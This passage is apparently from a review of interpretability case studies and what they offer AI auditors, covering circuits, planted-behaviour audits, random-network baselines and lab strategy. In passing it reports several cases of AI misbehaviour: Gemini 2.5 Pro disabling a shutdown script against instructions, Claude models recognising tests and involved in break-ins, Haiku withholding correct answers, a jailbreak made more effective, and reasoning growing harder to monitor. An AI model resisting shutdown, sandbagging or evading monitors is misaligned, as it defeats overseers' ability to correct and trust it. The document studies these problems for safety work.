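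| Claude 3.5 Haiku, size unpublished | Capitals, sums, rhymes, refusals | Swapping features between prompts | Three quarters of the prompts tried, and most of the computation on the rest | One to two hours per graph, plus experiments | The model's account of its own arithmetic is wrong |
| OpenAI's small models with nearly all weights zero | Closing strings and brackets in code | Predicting failures, then testing for them | 32 of the 41 connections of the quotation circuit's parts | About a day per circuit | A stray bracket in a comment causes errors |
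| AuditBench: Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 14 planted behaviours | Comparing guesses with the known behaviour | Every mechanism | Automated, 11,648 runs | Little that the best black-box tools missed |
| Claude models in use, sizes unpublished | Recognising tests; break-ins | Steering, with random features for comparison | Nearly every mechanism | Staff with full access | A perfect safety score depended partly on the tests looking like tests |

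The most complete explanations are of the smallest models, or of models that OpenAI trained specifically to be explainable. In the two cases closest to a real audit, AuditBench and the deployed Claude models, researchers traced almost no mechanisms. They found out what a model represented, and sometimes whether that representation mattered, but not how the model got from the prompt to the action.

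The labour involved also limits how many behaviours case studies can cover. At a day per circuit, one researcher would need about 40 years to explain 10,000 behaviours, and that rate comes from models built to make the work easy. Agents can speed up the work, but someone still has to check their explanations.

### Three ways a case study can help

A case study might explain a behaviour that matters in itself, produce a method that works on other models, or reveal a part that other models share.

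Explaining the behaviour itself has so far been of limited use to auditors, because most of the behaviours, such as closing a string, were harmless. The main exception is the Haiku study, in which Lindsey and colleagues observed the model working backwards from a user's suggested answer and found a way to make a jailbreak more effective.

The methods have been more useful. Other researchers automated the circuit search that Wang and colleagues did by hand on GPT-2 small, and attribution graphs later helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that interpretability contributes to safety mostly through its methods, because facts about a model very different from future systems are seldom useful in themselves. Their example is their own finding that models represent whether they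 know anything about a given person or thing. They think it mattered more as evidence that sparse autoencoders can find things nobody was looking for than for what it revealed about invented answers.

Recurring parts would save the most work, since an auditor could start from a catalogue of known parts. The evidence that parts recur is mixed. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found in toy transformers also appear in the naming circuit. But small networks trained on the same addition task learned different methods, and GPT-2 medium seems to choose names somewhat differently from GPT-2 small.

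A study of multiple-choice questions is more encouraging. In a short report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two options each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Haiku, like Chinchilla, has attention heads that attend to the correct option. Harm-detecting features and a refusal feature together reduced those heads' attention to it. When the researchers suppressed only the refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%.

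A score near 50% on two-option questions could come from guessing or from deliberately answering about half of them wrong. The recovery to 93% suggests that the right answer was still available inside the model when it gave the wrong one. The heads in Haiku and Chinchilla have similar roles but may work differently, so an auditor can borrow a hypothesis from an earlier case but has to test it on the new model.

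### Behaviours chosen because they are tractable

Many of the behaviours in the table consist of predicting a single token that is either right or wrong. Researchers choose such behaviours because circuit methods need a score, and it is easy to score "Mary" against "John". Sabotage may unfold over hundreds of steps, with no single token to measure.

Researchers select cases again when they publish. OpenAI's team described three circuits in detail because they looked simple, and the published Haiku cases all come from the quarter of prompts on which the method worked. Leo Gao, who led the sparse-model study, acknowledges in his December 2025 essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that neurons and connections picked at random from the whole model are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team isolated. A reader can't tell from three clean circuits how the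 next one will turn out, so an estimate of how often the method works, like Anthropic's one in four, is more informative than another clean example.

Hand-picked examples can also make networks look less understandable than they are. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took it as evidence that networks store concepts in arbitrary combinations of neurons, and it helped persuade much of the field that individual neurons were not worth studying. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network uses the combination, and that this was the only such circuit he ever saw. If he is right, one unrepresentative example contributed to years of research on sparse autoencoders.

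The individual findings can still be true, but selection limits what we can infer from them about behaviours nobody has tried to explain, which include most of the ones auditors worry about. The Haiku multiple-choice study suggests a partial way round this limit. The researchers reduced a behaviour that matters for safety, withholding an answer from a user, to a choice between two letters. However, choosing the wrong letter may have little in common with misleading someone over a long conversation.

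### Explaining a part does not rule out the rest

A developer would most like an audit to establish that a model has no mechanism for sabotage, but explaining circuits cannot establish this, however many are explained. The naming circuit uses 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. The study does not cover what the other 118 do, and even the 26 have other uses. Head 10.7, for example, suppresses repeated words in ordinary text.

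Case studies can support narrower claims of absence. Switching off a circuit shows whether the model has a complete backup for the circuit's task on the prompts tested. GPT-2 small had one, and OpenAI's sparse models did not. After a developer repairs a model by removing a mechanism, an auditor could use the same test to check whether another mechanism has taken over. The result would still cover only the behaviour and prompts tested.

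A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay suggested that researchers might find a valid explanation for each small region of the data but none for the whole. The naming circuit gives some reason to take this seriously, because the model used ten more connections when "Mary" appeared twice. If so, auditors would need to know where each explanation stops applying. The unusual prompts that trigger hidden behaviour are the most likely to fall outside all of the explanations.

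Testing can't establish that a behaviour is absent either, so this limitation is not a reason to rely on testing alone. The danger is treating a list of explained behaviours as evidence of safety. The first risk of interpretability that Barez and colleagues discuss is false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the fish's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. A scan measures so many points that some will pass a statistical test by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this. (Someone who makes 200 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold should expect about ten false alarms.)

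In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has a similar problem. They collect cases where standard methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. For instance, researchers using sparse autoencoders found interpretable-looking features in random transformers. Other researchers proved that methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm can, in general, find a match in a random network.

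Their own experiments used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. They trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an older language model from Google. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing. They then repeated the experiment on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. No layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. On a second task, recognising parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies.

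Random networks do well because the words themselves carry information. "Dreadful" and "delightful" are already different tokens in the input, and random layers scramble the difference without erasing it. In a third experiment, the researchers gave Pythia-160M the names of places and trained probes to predict their latitude and longitude. The model's initial word vectors accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and still accounted for about 38% after passing through random layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than random layers, so training had added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

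The proposed remedy is to run the same method on a set of randomised networks and count how many do at least as well as the real one:

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that do as well) / (1 + number of randomised networks)

If 3 out of 100 randomised networks do as well, p is 4/101, or about 4%. With only 20, p can still fall below 5%, since its lowest possible value is 1/21. Researchers do not have to retrain anything, and they can randomise only some of the layers to find out which ones matter.

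A low p-value shows that the trained network differs from a random one, but several explanations of the trained network may still fit. In the paper's small example, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher removes either component, the network still gives the right answers, so the other one alone looks like the whole circuit. A preference for smaller circuits doesn't help the researcher choose between A and B. But if the researcher forces A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas a circuit with only B would output 0. Only the circuit with both components passes every such test. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the rival explanations, so Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report all the explanations that still fit, along with how uncertain the results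 are. They exempt exploratory work meant only to generate hypotheses.

This objection is more damaging to probes and autoencoder features than to the best evidence in the seven cases, because a random network would not answer "Sacramento" when somebody inserted features for California. But the objection also applies to circuits. Drori's pruning experiment on sparse models found an accurate circuit for a nonsense rule that the model had never learned, which is close to the dead salmon result. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sensibly included random features as a control for this problem.

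In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) want the field to agree on checks like these. They note that the two conflicting explanations of networks that combine rearrangements of objects both passed peer review. They propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticisms of a study at any time, and where guidelines develop from the checks that prove useful. Their early examples include testing on random samples instead of favourable ones, reporting negative results, and running the method on random models. They also warn that passing a checklist could make a study look more rigorous than it is.

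*Position* (2026) asks researchers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, and audits ten interpretability papers on this point, including the naming-circuit study. Barez and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the proposal for a reviewing platform, offer a framework for judging interpretability claims on five dimensions within a single protocol. It addresses hand-picked results and missing baselines, among other problems. Such standards would make it easier to tell a sound case study from a weak one, but explaining a behaviour would remain as hard as before.

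### When simpler methods do as well

An auditor could have made several of the findings in these cases through testing alone, including GPT-2 small's trouble with "the keys" and Haiku's backward reasoning.

The DeepMind team had a similar experience with sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 studying. It measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations from a given number of features, but later decided that this was a poor guide to their usefulness. The team had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but it generally did not. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. The team adds that autoencoders were no better than simpler steering vectors at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests.

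The same post describes an investigation that needed no internal tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, was solving a series of maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that this apparent self-preservation was confusion, because the model could not both finish the task and allow the shutdown. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

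That worked because the written reasoning was informative, but by late 2026 the leading developers were reporting that such reasoning had become harder to monitor. Internal methods also have an advantage when nobody knows what to look for. The DeepMind team still considers autoencoders powerful for open-ended discovery, but thinks that researchers with a definite question are better off building a dataset around it. This suggests that auditors try prompts and written reasoning first, and turn to internal methods when those stop yielding results or look untrustworthy.

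A commenter on Gao's essay points to a longer-term problem with simple methods, including white-box ones. If developers keep selecting or training models to avoid a warning sign, they encourage models that hide the sign. Understanding the cause would let developers correct it directly, and a check based on that understanding might be harder to evade. This is plausible, but none of the seven cases tested it.

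### Whether anyone can understand a whole model

Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in 2025 that large models are probably too complex to reduce to mechanisms people can understand. They said researchers should study high-level patterns in the models' representations instead of building explanations up from individual parts.

Gao acknowledges that complete understanding might be impossible but thinks the attempt is worthwhile. He compares it to debugging software. A programmer without a debugger has the program print a few values and guesses from them what went wrong. Each run gives only a little information, which can mislead. A programmer with a debugger can watch the program run and may discover several false assumptions at once. Gao expects understanding a model to help in the same way when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, for example when an auditor wants to know whether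 a model is scheming. He also argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models if people know why it works.

The Haiku study offers some support for comparing attribution graphs to a debugger. Researchers expected to find that the model wrote rhymes without planning, but they found that it did plan. However, a debugger works on code whose variables already have names, and it can show all of them, whereas attribution graphs show only part of a model's computation.

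Gao cites much simpler circuits as evidence of progress. The naming circuit's 26 attention heads have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in all. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He concedes that the comparison is awkward, because his team trained new models to be interpretable, but he guesses that the techniques will extend to existing ones. He also says researchers have plenty of room to measure further progress, because every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests they can devise.

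Another commenter replied that full human understanding is unattainable, because a model absorbs much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of it. Gao might settle for a person who can answer any specific question about the model, given enough time. But a perfect answer would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the network invalidates it, so the person would again have to deal with all the detail. Gao could also accept answers that are only much more reliable than those from simpler methods. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this goal, but now thinks that self-repair and heads that work against the right answer make it hard to reach in practice, and also questions why it should be called ambitious.

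For ordinary models, the backup heads and unexplained gaps in the naming circuit mostly support the commenter's view, but OpenAI's sparse circuits look better on this point. The commenter likes most of the research Gao describes and wants it to continue, so the two disagree mainly about what it can achieve.

Cammarata is more optimistic than either of them. He says his retrained image network is the first non-trivial neural network he feels he mostly understands, and that versions across a 300-fold range of sizes are broadly readable. He thinks many neurons that look like jumbles started with one function and expanded into related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata reports similar results in language models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3, but calls his essay a working hypothesis. Even if nearly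 every neuron has a function people can understand, someone would still have to explain how the neurons together produce a particular decision.

### Where the laboratories stand

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that a few case studies had strongly influenced his thinking. The team now starts from a safety problem and chooses a "proxy task", where success can be measured on today's models and would count as real progress on the problem. One example is finding a goal that other researchers have planted in a model. The team tries the simplest methods first and aims to drop a line of exploration after about two weeks without promising signs.

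The DeepMind team also asks for stronger justification for work on toy models, very small language models such as GPT-2 small, and models with planted behaviours, because the quirks of these models may not carry over to leading models. At least four of the seven cases would need that justification. The team does not want ambitious reverse-engineering to stop and says it can't rule out that more time and investment would make it work.

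One critic of the change objected that nobody can plan the most important discoveries by their expected benefits. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them. The critic worries that AI safety researchers are settling for modest improvements and giving up on a solution. Others replied that modest improvements account for most progress and could reduce the risks substantially. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs. Its members disagree about how much of it to do, but they think researchers already do too much because they enjoy it.

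Anthropic described a similar shift a year later. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that its interpretability team had aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main applied goals are to detect misaligned thinking that a model does not write down and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

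Lindsey attributes the change partly to growing demand. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read text may miss more. Investigations of incidents such as the break-ins also tend to depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Monitoring and incident investigation therefore both need methods that examine a model's internals, though not necessarily ones that identify a circuit.

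OpenAI is still working on full explanations through its sparse models. Gao, who says his essay gives his own opinion and not necessarily his team's, thinks better measures of interpretability could lead to an understandable model about as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model. Studying it might show researchers how to build an understandable GPT-2. In 2026, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.
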